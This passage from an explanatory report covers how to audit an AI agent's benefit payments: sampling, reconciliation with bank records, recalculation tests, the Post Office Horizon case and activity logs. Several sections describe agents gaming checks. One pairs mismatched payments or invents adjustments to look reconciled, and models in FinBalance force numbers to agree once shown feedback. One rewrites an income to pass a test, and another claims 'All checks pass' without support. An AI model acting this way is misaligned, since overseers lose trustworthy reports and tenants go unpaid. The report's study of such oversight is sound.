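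If the error rate is 1% or higher, officers will probably have to check every record. A full hand count settles an election's outcome, assuming that auditors read the ballots correctly, but a full check at the housing office would still miss 74 errors. The office should base its bets on the errors officers can find, using 0.63% instead of 1% as the rate to rule out.

Shekhar and colleagues also showed how an AI system's scores for how suspicious each transaction looks can reduce the number of manual checks. If the scores are known to be accurate, auditors can select suspicious transactions more often and correct for this in the estimate. If their accuracy is unknown, as with a new company or period, the method uses the results of the manual checks to set how much weight the scores get. The main experiments used simulated transactions, 200 of them in one test, so the savings on real accounts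 remain uncertain.

### Combining machine flags with human checks

Prediction-powered inference also uses cheap machine judgements to improve an estimate based on human ones. Software or a second AI model flags suspicious records across the whole office, and officers check a random sample that includes both flagged and unflagged records. The sample shows how far the flags are from the truth. For an error rate, the formula from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, becomes:

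estimate = share flagged in all records − (share flagged in the sample − share wrong in the sample)

Suppose a program flags 400 of the office's 20,000 records, or 2%. Officers check a random sample of 1,000 records and find ten errors, or 1%. The program had flagged 23 of the sampled records, or 2.3%, including eight of the ten with errors. The flags in the sample overstated the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 2% flagged across all records gives an estimated error rate of 0.7%. This is lower than the officers' 1% because the sample happened to include 23 flagged records, when its proportional share was 20.

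In this example, however, the flags make the estimate less precise. The program and the officers disagreed on 17 records (15 false alarms and two missed errors), while only 10 records were wrong. When errors are this rare, the basic method helps only if there are fewer disagreements than errors. A more accurate program that caught eight of the 10 errors with only two false alarms would reduce the margin of error from 0.62 to 0.42 percentage points. *PPI++* (2023) makes the method safer by adjusting how much weight the flags get. With a weight of about one-third, even the less accurate program improves the estimate a little:

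| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' checks alone | 1.0% | ±0.62 points |
| Flags at full weight | 0.7% | ±0.83 points |
| Flags at about one-third weight | 0.9% | ±0.53 points |

Researchers already apply these methods to AI output. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with many AI judgements, and tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live product trial. A related correction gave less encouraging results when Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. They calculated how many human labels each judge would save once people had measured its error rates. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved any labels on text questions, and none would have on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged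 GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly.

All these estimates depend on how the office chooses which records officers check. If officers look only at flagged records, they will never see the two errors the program missed, and the correction will be wrong. The basic method also assumes the checked records come from the same mix as the rest. After a model update, the office needs a new sample to find out whether the flags still work.

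## Reconciling the records with independent sources

Reconciliation means matching two separately written sets of records item by item and explaining every difference. Sampling leaves most of the hypothetical housing office's errors in place, but reconciliation can cover every record because software does most of the matching. For example, the office could match the payments in its agent's ledger with the payments its bank made, and officers would check only the items that don't match.

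The office has to choose an independent record and decide which details identify the same event in both records (the matching key). It then has to match the records in both directions, sort the differences by type, and trace each difference to evidence.

### Choosing the second record

An independent record comes from a party or system that the agent and its harness don't control. The right choice depends on the error the office wants to find:

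| Second record | Who writes it | An error it can expose | An error it can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of completed payments | The bank | A payment that the bank rejected or made twice | A payment based on the wrong income |
| Income record | The employer, through the tax authority | A misread or altered payslip | Cash earnings that nobody declared |
| Current rent list | The landlord | A rent the agent copied wrongly | A rent the landlord overstated |
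| List of incoming documents | The mailroom's scanner | A payslip the agent never opened | A pay rise the tenant never reported |

The bank's list must show completed payments. The file of payment instructions that the office sent to the bank is not a substitute, because the agent probably produced it from the ledger, and the two would match even if the bank had rejected half the payments. An officer or a separate program should fetch the list, since the agent could drop some lines when downloading and saving it.

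A single missing payment proves the ledger incomplete. Zhao points out that proving it complete requires a second record in which every relevant action is bound to appear. If the housing office keeps another bank account for emergency payments, a perfect match between the ledger and the main account doesn't show whether the ledger includes those payments.

### Matching 20,000 payments

Suppose the agent's ledger for the month lists 20,000 payments totalling £12,000,000, and the bank file lists 19,998 totalling £11,998,200, which is £1,800 less.

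The office matches records by case number and month. Names would be unreliable because two tenants can have the same name, and amounts would be worse because many payments are exactly £600.

The software first takes each ledger entry and looks for it in the bank file. Five payments, worth £3,000, aren't there. It then takes each bank payment and looks for it in the ledger, where three, worth £1,800, are missing. The other 19,995 payments appear in both records, but five of them have different amounts, and for those five the ledger is £600 higher in total. These differences account for the whole gap:

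£3,000 − £1,800 + £600 = £1,800

Matching ledger entries to bank records tests whether the recorded payments were made (occurrence). Matching in the other direction tests whether the ledger includes every payment the bank made (completeness). The software must also match payments to entries one to one. Otherwise, if the bank paid a tenant twice, both payments would match the same entry and nobody would notice the duplicate.

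At this point the office knows that the records disagree but not which one is wrong. Suppose officers trace the 13 differences and find these causes:

| Cause | Payments | Ledger minus bank | Evidence | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent after the bank's monthly cut-off | 3 | +£1,800 | The next day's bank file | Confirms that the payments arrived |
| Rejected because of wrong account numbers | 2 | +£1,200 | The bank's rejection notices | Pays the tenants |
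| Sent twice after a connection failed | 2 | −£1,200 | Two bank payments for one ledger entry | Recovers the money |
| Emergency payment by an officer | 1 | −£600 | The signed approval | Adds it to the ledger |
| Corrected in the ledger after payment | 5 | +£600 | The ledger's earlier version | Pays each tenant another £120 |

In the last group, the agent had failed to apply the £400 income threshold and paid five tenants £480 each instead of £600. It later corrected the ledger but sent no more money. The ledger now correctly records what each tenant was owed, and the bank file correctly records what each was paid, so overwriting either one with the other would be a mistake.

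The three late payments come to £1,800, exactly the gap between the totals. A manager who only wanted to explain the gap could stop there and miss the other ten differences, which cancel out. Two tenants would still have no payment and five would have too little.

In a formal bank reconciliation, the accountant corrects the ledger's record of money paid, then subtracts payments still on their way. Here, they remove the two rejected payments (£1,200), add the two duplicates (£1,200) and the emergency payment (£600), and reduce the five wrong amounts by a total of £600. The corrected total is still £12,000,000. Subtracting the £1,800 in late payments gives the bank's figure of £11,998,200.

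Even at half an hour each, tracing the 13 differences would take six and a half hours, compared with 2,000 hours to check every record by hand.

Officers won't always find the evidence they need. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an office loses an hour of its approval log when it moves the data to new storage, so nobody can tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao calls such a case undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate problem. The housing office should do the same if part of a bank file is missing, because the payments missing from the file may well have gone out.

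### When the totals agree

A control total is a figure that an office calculates at one stage of a process and compares at the next, to check that nothing has been lost. If the mailroom scans 20,000 payslips and the agent's records cite only 19,960, the office knows it must check the other 40. A control total would also reveal that a monthly sum left out the last tenants because the file was too long for the model.

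Control totals are quick to compare, but errors can offset one another. Suppose the five payments with different amounts are now £1,200 lower in the ledger than in the bank file, instead of £600 higher:

£3,000 − £1,800 − £1,200 = £0

Both records now total £12,000,000, although the same 13 items don't match. Someone who compared only the money would see no problem.

The number of payments would still reveal the discrepancy, because the ledger lists 20,000 and the bank file lists 19,998. But counts can also agree by accident, for instance if five payments are missing from each record. Some offices therefore add up the case numbers as well. This sum, called a hash total, has no meaning of its own, but it changes if the wrong case is paid. If the bank pays case 10,421 instead of case 10,412, the two hash totals differ by nine.

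Even together, the three totals cannot detect swapped amounts. If a tenant due £500 receives £700 and another due £700 receives £500, the count, the total paid and the sum of the case numbers all still match. Only item-by-item matching finds the error. Control totals are therefore useful as an early warning during the month, but the full reconciliation has to wait for the bank file.

### Orders, deliveries and invoices

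Businesses often do a three-way match before they pay for a purchase. They compare the purchase order (what the buyer agreed to), the receipt (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier charged).

Suppose the housing office orders 50 scanners at £400 each. Only 45 arrive, but the supplier bills for all 50. The £20,000 invoice matches the order, but the receipt supports a payment of only £18,000. If the supplier had billed for 45 scanners at £440 each, the quantity would match the receipt, but the price would not match the order.

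Matching the order, receipt and invoice works because different people normally write them. A purchasing officer places the order, someone else unpacks the boxes and records the delivery, and the supplier sends the invoice. If an agent places the order and also records the delivery, using the supplier's dispatch email as its evidence, the receipt only repeats the supplier's claim. The office can fix this by having someone count the scanners that arrive.

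Many companies accept small differences to avoid delaying payments. With a 2% tolerance, a supplier could overcharge by 1.9% on every order and always pass, which would cost £19,000 on £1 million of purchases. Adding up the accepted differences for each supplier would reveal the pattern.

### When both records contain the same error

If the agent wrongly stores the tenant's income as £1,040, the ledger and the bank file both show a payment of £708, so they match. If all 200 wrong records at the office arose this way, the bank reconciliation would find none of them.

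To find these errors, the office has to compare the stored incomes with another source, such as the tax authority's records, which might be two months old. If 5% of tenants' incomes change each month, about 1,950 of the 20,000 incomes will differ because the tax record is out of date (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%). Officers would have to search for about 200 errors among more than 2,000 differences.

The office could avoid most of these timing differences by waiting until May, when the tax authority's March figures arrive, and comparing them with the incomes it stored for March. But by then the tenant would have received at least £216 too much. The two sources may also define income differently, for instance if only one counts travel refunds, so the office has to adjust for that before it matches the records.

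For some events, no second record exists. If a tenant mentions income from a lodger only in a phone call that the agent answers, the agent's note is the only account of what she said. The phone system can show that a call took place, so the office can at least check that every call has a note. Recording the call would let an officer check whether the note is accurate. Zhao recommends naming a second writer in advance for each type of important action, which would make the office notice such gaps before a dispute. The same two-way matching works for an agent's activity log.

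### Who clears the differences

An office may want the agent to do the reconciliation too. This is risky if the agent can decide which differences to close, especially if it has been told to leave as few open as possible.

In the example, the five payments that appear only in the ledger and the three that appear only in the bank file are all for £600. An agent that matched them by amount could pair three from each side and report two unmatched payments instead of eight. It might pair the two rejected payments with the two duplicates and one of the late payments with the emergency payment, leaving only two late payments, which would clear the next day. The reconciliation would look almost perfect, but two tenants would still have no rent money. An agent could also hide a difference by inventing an adjustment.

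Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, recommends that when AI automates reconciliations, people check the items it matched with high confidence and the system hold unmatched items until a person has reviewed them. An office that reviewed only the unmatched items would miss incorrect matches.

A fixed program can safely clear some differences, such as those caused by a late payment that appears in the next day's bank file with the same case number and amount. For the rest, the agent can suggest an explanation and attach the evidence, but someone who can't edit the ledger should decide whether to accept it.

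Managers should also see the number of open differences and their gross value, which counts every difference as positive. In the original example, the gross value is £5,400 (£3,000 + £1,800 + £600) and the net difference is £1,800. In the version where the totals agree, the gross value is £6,000 and the net difference is zero.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. If Horizon showed £10,000 and a subpostmaster counted £8,000, the branch had a £2,000 shortfall.

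A shortfall could mean that money was missing or that Horizon was wrong. Telling these apart would have required evidence about the individual transactions and the software's faults. The Post Office treated Horizon as correct and held the subpostmasters liable.

Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports evidence to the public inquiry that the Post Office knew about bugs in its Horizon accounting system that subpostmasters could not have seen. It did not disclose these bugs to the people it prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015. Group litigation led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates established in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable. Courts then began to overturn convictions in larger numbers, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash the others. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss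 referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon caused the shortfalls in their accounts.

The subpostmasters could do the first part of a reconciliation, comparing their cash count with the ledger, but they couldn't trace the difference to its cause. A tenant whom the housing office asks to repay £108 is in a better position because she has her own payslip and bank statement. She would still need the income figure the office stored and its calculation to see that the agent had swapped two digits.

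Similar disputes continue over Capture, an earlier Post Office system. In March 2026, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a statement from a computer-produced document to prove first that the computer was operating properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains that Parliament's repeal of that section left the present common law rule in place.

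The repeal followed advice from the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Paul Marshall, whose criticism Solicitors Journal cites, argues that the Commission wrongly believed that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. The agent's £1,040 entry fits neither belief, because it looks normal and no officer typed it.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Solicitors Journal calls the change in the law "fatal" for the subpostmasters and notes that the Post Office had argued for it. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The Ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. These accounts are compatible, because a rule can determine who has to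 produce evidence even if nobody mentions it in court. But they suggest that a new rule would help little if defendants still couldn't get the system's records.

According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the software must then prove that it was. But it is hard for defendants to show a possible fault. In the Lords debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

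The Ministry asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It warned that requiring proof that every computer worked could slow cases, and it wanted any change to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, rather than evidence that a device merely records. At the housing office, the payment the agent calculated would count as generated evidence and the scanned payslip as recorded evidence. The income the agent extracted from the scan would be harder to classify.

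On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter of the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Hansard, he also cited her letter about other countries. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols.

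The rules have not yet filled the gap. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, leave the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. The committee that writes the rules may also have limited power to fill it. According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, it agreed that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common law rule, so removing it may need an Act of Parliament. Procedural rules could still make it easier to challenge a system.

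The presumption therefore appears to remain in force as of early October 2026. Changing criminal procedure would also not directly help a tenant who disputes a repayment demand outside the criminal courts. Arbuthnot asked the minister to pursue the issue through the civil rules as well.

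## Recalculation and automated tests

The hypothetical housing office can check its agent's calculations with a short program that recalculates all 20,000 payments in seconds. Other programs can check for impossible values and for changes nobody asked for. These tests take little effort to repeat, so the office can run them on every record before each round of payments. But they find an error only if the stored records break a rule or are inconsistent with each other, and a misread payslip often causes neither problem.

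### Rules for a single record

The simplest tests are rules about what a record may contain. A format rule requires a number where a number belongs, a range rule sets limits, and a linking rule compares two fields. The office might start with these:

```
for each record:
    flag if income is blank, negative or above 10,000
    flag if payment is above rent
    flag if income is 400 or less and payment differs from rent
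    flag if the record cites no payslip from the last 35 days
```

The second and third rules link fields, and both follow from the office's payment formula.

Range rules are hard to set well. If the agent stores annual incomes in the monthly field, a tenant who earns £1,400 a month appears with £16,800, which the first rule flags, but one who earns £800 appears with £9,600, which passes. A limit of £5,000 would catch both, but officers would also have to look at every tenant who really did receive a large bonus.

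### Recalculating every payment

Recalculation means computing a figure again from its stored inputs with separate, fixed code:

```
for each record:
    excess   = max(0, income - 400)
    expected = max(0, rent - 0.30 * excess)
    if payment differs from expected by a penny or more:
        flag the record and show both amounts
```

Recalculating the payments in code catches the error of paying a tenant £480 instead of £600, which happened because the agent forgot the £400 threshold. It also catches the £600 payment that the agent left unchanged after her income rose to £1,900. A live spreadsheet formula would have prevented the second error, but agents often enter only a number.

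Writing the code can expose gaps in the rule. Taken literally, the office's rule gives a negative payment to a tenant with a £900 rent who earns more than £3,400. The second "max" turns that into zero, but somebody has to decide that the rule means zero. Without that decision, the agent might treat similar cases differently.

An officer should write the test code from the published rule, or at least check it against cases worked out by hand. With a rent of £900, an income of £400 should give £900, £401 should give £899.70, and £1,400 should give £600. If the agent writes its own test, it may leave the £400 threshold out of both the original calculation and the test, and get £480 both times for the £1,400 income.

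Mistakes that are only in the test code are easier to notice. If the threshold rises from £400 to £450 and nobody updates the code, the program will flag every correct payment to a tenant who earns more than £400.

### Comparing each version with the last

A version test compares this month's file with last month's and looks for changes that no document supports:

```
for each case in last month's file or this month's file:
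    for each field:
        if the value changed and no document allows that change:
            flag the case, the field and both values
```

A new payslip allows the recorded income and payment to change. A change to the rent also needs an officer's approval. The list of allowed changes should come from the mailroom and the approval system, because an agent that compiled the list could include its own mistakes as allowed changes.

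This test would flag a missing case, or two tenants whose rents the agent had swapped. Recalculation would miss the swap if the agent had also updated both payments to match.

OfficeEditBench, Wu and Wu's test of file editing, shows how often comparing file versions can reveal problems that checking only the requested changes would miss. On its medium tasks, eight of the 45 WorkBuddy files that got full marks for the requested content still failed, as did five of 49 for Codex.

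A version test isn't enough on its own either, because an agent that did nothing all month would pass the one at the housing office. When Wu and Wu ran their hard-task tests on unedited files, the files scored 100 out of 100 for preserving existing content and zero for making the requested changes.

Some flagged changes are harmless. WorkBuddy's operator blamed five failures on Word documents in which the software had renumbered the internal labels for text styles. The office can reduce such false alarms by comparing the values of named fields instead of whole files.

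### Testing relations

A relation test checks whether two results differ as they should, so it can work even when nobody knows the right answer to either case. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. For example, above the £400 threshold, £100 more income must lower a tenant's payment by £30. The office can run the agent on a test case, raise the income by £100, run it again and compare the two payments.

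Testing one relation is rarely enough. An agent that omits the threshold deducts 30% of the whole income, so its payments also fall by £30 and it passes the first test. A second test raises the income from £300 to £400, which should not change the payment. That agent's payment would again fall by £30, so it would fail.

The office can also apply the first relation to its stored records without rerunning the agent. If a tenant's rent stayed the same and her income rose from £1,400 to £1,900, her payment should be £150 lower than last month.

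Since the office has a written rule for payments, recalculation is the stronger test of the arithmetic. Relation tests are more useful for checking how the agent reads documents, where no fixed code can compute the right answer. An officer could copy a payslip, change only the year-to-date total and give both versions to the agent. If the recorded income changes, the agent is reading the wrong line. This requires extra model runs, so the office might do it for each payslip layout instead of each payslip.

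### Why a wrong income can pass

Suppose the agent misreads the tenant's income on a new payslip as £1,040 instead of £1,400. The automated tests accept the change because £1,040 is within the allowed range and there is a new payslip. The recalculation program starts from the stored £1,040 and gets £708, which matches what the agent paid, so it confirms the arithmetic even though the payment is wrong. The error can be found only by checking the payslip.

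| Error at the invented office | Single-record rules | Recalculation | Version test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forgets the threshold and pays £480 | Miss it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Agent stores the annual income of £16,800 as monthly | Find it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Agent raises the rent to £950 without approval and updates the payment | Miss it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Agent counts a £120 travel refund as wages | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |
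| Agent reads £1,400 as £1,040 | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

More tests of the same stored fields would not help with the last two rows.

### Replaying a model's own entries

Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, measured how much recalculation reveals about accounts that AI models produce. They generated 710 records, each a bundle of documents such as invoices, bank statements and contracts for an imaginary business. The easiest bundles had about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest about 25 to 35, including some irrelevant ones. The models had to write journal entries (the individual postings to accounts), cite the documents behind each one, and report the final balance sheet.

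For the 480 records with consistent documents, a fixed program had calculated the right entries and balances, so scoring needed no human judgement. Tumpati and colleagues scored both the balance sheet that the model reported and the one that their own ledger program produced from the model's entries. If the entries were right but the model had added them up wrongly, only the second balance sheet would be correct.

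| Model | Reported balance sheet exactly right | Replayed balance sheet exactly right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 |

No model got much more than 46% of its reported balance sheets right. For four of the six models, balance sheets recalculated from their entries were correct more often than the reported ones, by 26 to 41 percentage points. A small gap can also occur when the entries are incomplete. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have, and its balance sheets mostly agreed with them.

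Replaying the entries can produce a correct balance sheet even when they cite the wrong documents, because replaying ignores citations. On a smaller split of 143 records, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were correct. A citation with one document too many or too few counted as wrong. Telling the model more firmly to cite correctly lowered the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble choosing between similar documents.

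When a housing officer uses a citation as a shortcut to check a recorded income, the cited payslip may show a different month's figures. The officer then has to search for the right payslip, and may wrongly conclude that the recorded income is an error.

Each of the other 230 records contained a deliberate contradiction, such as a business using an expired tax exemption certificate to charge no tax. The right response was to name the problem and report no balance sheet. The six models recognised that something was wrong in 80% of attempts and named the right problem in 72%. They identified 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance didn't fit the transactions, but only 23% of the unsupported claims to recover tax on purchases.

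An accountant reviewed all 143 records in the smaller split and rejected none, so bad answer keys probably don't explain the low scores. The documents were also cleaner than real ones, which should have made the task easier. But none of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and in the main test they had to produce the balance sheet without running code. A newer agent that uses a script to add the figures might have almost no gap, though it could still cite the wrong documents.

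### Letting an agent see its tests

Tumpati and colleagues also showed the models the differences after their first answer and gave them one chance to revise. For example, the harness might report that a model had put current assets at $48,500 while its own entries came to $51,300. The harness did not reveal the right answer.

Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen and Claude Haiku each gained 30 to 33 points in reported balance sheets but became worse at identifying contradictions, by 13, 17 and 52 points respectively. The smaller split had 23 contradictory records, so these drops amount to about three, four and 12 records, and Gemini's could be due to chance. A second round of feedback increased Gemini's gain to about 36 points and its drop to about 22.

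Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the differences lead a model to make the numbers agree when it should report that the documents conflict. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because by their description the harness sends differences when the first answer has not reported a contradiction, and those records were already misses. Some of the loss may come from first answers that differed between the runs with and without feedback.

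It is safest to use fixed code instead of the model for any calculation the code can do. If the ledger program had replaced Gemini's balance sheets with the replayed ones, the share that were correct would have risen from 23.5% to 54.8% without any feedback. The housing office's program can likewise calculate each payment from the stored rent and income.

Feedback is riskier when there are several ways to pass a test. Suppose a record holds an income of £1,900 and an old payment of £600, and the agent receives a message that the two don't match. It could correctly lower the payment to £450, or it could change the income back to £1,400, which would pass the recalculation test but overpay the tenant by £150. The office can prevent this by locking the income field during corrections and running the version test again afterwards.

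An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when it cannot resolve a record. If a payslip shows 100 hours at £12 an hour but gross pay of £1,400, the agent should send the case to an officer. A test harness that rejects every record with a blank income would encourage the agent to choose either £1,200 or £1,400. The harness should therefore accept "Documents conflict" as an entry that holds the payment until an officer has reviewed the case.

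The office can safely show the agent its format rules, because format errors usually have one obvious fix. It should keep some other tests hidden, run them only after the agent has finished, and save the agent's first answers as well as its corrected ones. If feedback eliminates failures on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, the agent may be fixing what the tests measure without fixing the records. FinBalance did not try hidden tests, so how well this works is an open question.

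### Planting errors to measure the tests

If the tests flag nothing for a month, the records may be good or the tests may be poor. To find out which, the office can add known errors to a copy of its records and count how many the tests catch. It can use the same method to measure its officers. It should also run the tests on records that officers have confirmed are right, to count false alarms.

Wu and Wu checked their own tests this way. On their 50 easy tasks, the tests accepted all 50 correct files and rejected all 50 unedited ones, as well as all 50 files that contained the right edit plus one unrelated change. The files with an unrelated change still scored 90 out of 100 on average, so a pass mark of 90 would have let many of them through. In two further probes, the tests correctly rejected a fixed number in place of a formula and text that only looked like a date.

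For the hard tasks, the tests rejected all 12 deliberately wrong files. Even if those files were a random sample of possible errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 78% (0.05 to the power 1/12) at 95% confidence. But people chose the files, and Wu and Wu acknowledge that the tests and the correct files may share the same assumptions. At the housing office, someone who didn't write the tests should choose the errors to plant.

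The mix of planted errors also affects the result. Suppose the office plants 100 errors of each of three kinds, but most of its 200 real errors are misread incomes:

| Kind of error | Planted | Found | Real errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Unrequested change | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Misread income | 100 | 5 | 150 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 205 (68%) | 200 | 58 (29%) |

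Estimating each kind of error separately gives 25 + 25 + 8/0.05, or 210 errors, which is much closer to the truth than an estimate from the totals alone. A manager who saw only the totals would assume that the 58 real errors found were 68% of all errors, and estimate 85. The 5% detection rate is very uncertain because it is based on five finds, so the office would still need to compare a sample of incomes with payslips.

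### Benford's law and unusual records

Some tests look for records that are merely unusual. Benford's law describes how often each leading digit appears in many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large:

share of numbers that start with d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law predicts that, in many real-world datasets, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Auditors can apply the law to a company's invoices, where an excess of amounts just under an approval limit might show up as too many leading fours or nines.

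The first-digit test is poorly suited to the housing office. If most payments are between £300 and £900, few will start with 1, and a correct file will fail. The test also compares whole groups of numbers, so a failure doesn't show which record is wrong. If the agent changes £1,400 to £1,040, the test won't detect the error, because the first digit stays the same.

Anomaly detection scores records by how far they depart from a pattern, such as a tenant's history. If a tenant's recorded income fell from £1,400 last month to £1,040 this month, a rule that flags changes of more than 20% would flag the new figure, which is 26% lower. The rule can't show whether the agent misread the payslip or the tenant's employer cut her hours, so an officer still has to open the payslip.

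Most flags will be false alarms. Suppose the rule flags 120 of the 200 wrong records, along with 3% of the 19,800 correct ones because those tenants' incomes did change. Of these 714 flags, 594 are false. Checking them all takes about 71 hours, and officers may grow careless after seeing five correct records for each wrong one. But a random sample of 714 records would contain only about seven errors, so the rule is a good way to choose which payslips to open first, as long as nobody treats the unflagged records as correct.

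### What auditors must do when software tests everything

Auditors of company accounts face the same limits when they use software to test every transaction. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, amended two standards to cover this practice, which it calls technology-assisted analysis. The amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first calendar year they cover. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, points out that the amendments don't deal with AI specifically.

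Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors who flag items for investigation must determine whether the items indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. If auditors test only selected items, they must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. At the housing office, 50 payments made without applying the threshold would therefore raise the questions of how much the office owes the tenants and why nothing stopped the payments.

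Auditors don't always have to investigate flagged items one by one. For example, if differences between invoices and payments all come from exchange rates, auditors may be able to examine them as a group. This example comes from the PCAOB's reasoning in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB.

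Some commenters asked whether a test that covers every item and flags none is enough by itself, and the PCAOB declined to give a general answer. According to the notice, if software matches the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped, using only the company's own data, and finds no differences, auditors may still need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts that came from outside the company. Under AS 2301, doing more of a test can't address a risk unless the evidence is reliable and relevant, so repeating a calculation for 20,000 stored incomes doesn't show that the incomes are right.

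The amendments also cover electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed to its auditor. Auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over it. Several large audit firms objected that this could mean testing every document, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024). The SEC replied that auditors could still adjust their work to the risk.

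The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) later relaxed the requirement. Auditors may skip the separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. An office whose agent can rename, convert or overwrite payslip files would have trouble showing this. It could store the scanner's original images where the agent can read them but not change them.

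International standards are moving in a similar direction. In August 2026 the international auditing standards board, IAASB (2026), proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standards board (AUASB), auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, instead of only considering it as they must now. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability, and it encourages auditors to use technology. The target date for final standards in IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) is the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to periods that begin about 18 months after approval, which would be around mid-2029.

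## Activity logs: who wrote them and what they leave out

Automated tests can show that a stored payment breaks the rule, but not how the wrong figure got into the record. An officer at the fictional housing office needs the activity log to find that out. The harness usually writes the log, so the officer is trusting the same software that did the work.

### What a useful entry holds

Suppose the agent reads the tenant's new payslip and raises her recorded income from £1,400 to £1,900. A log entry that reads "Updated income" would be little help in a dispute. A useful entry would hold at least these details:

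| Detail | Example | What an officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Update the income field | See what kind of change the agent made |
| Arguments | Case 8,350, from £1,400 to £1,900 | Compare the entry with the case record |
| Source | Payslip image 60218, page 1, "Gross pay 1,900.00" | Check the figure against the document |
| Model version | The model's name and version, and the version of its instructions | Find other records that the same version wrote |
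| Time | 3 April 2026, 10:14:07 | Put the steps in order |
| Approval | None needed for income; a reference number for a rent change | Look up the approval in the system that issued it |

A draft standard by the IETF, which develops internet standards, sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit records. The fields include the action the agent requested, but Zhao points out that they omit the action's arguments. Arguments are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as an email's recipient, and they determine what the action does. A housing log that met only this minimum could show that the agent changed an income figure without showing the new amount.

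Each entry also needs a correlation identifier, a reference number that appears in other systems' records of the same event. An officer can use it to find the matching database change or approval without guessing from timestamps.

The log should also separate what a tool returned from what the agent wrote about it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding agent's log, in which a tool reported that one test file was unchanged and the agent's next message began "All checks pass". The tool's output does not support that broader claim.

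### How a hash chain works

Many secure logs use a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new entry)

Suppose the agent misreads the tenant's £1,400 income as £1,040 and its log has three entries. Real fingerprints are often 64 characters long, but these invented ones have four:

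| Entry | What the hash covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened payslip | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
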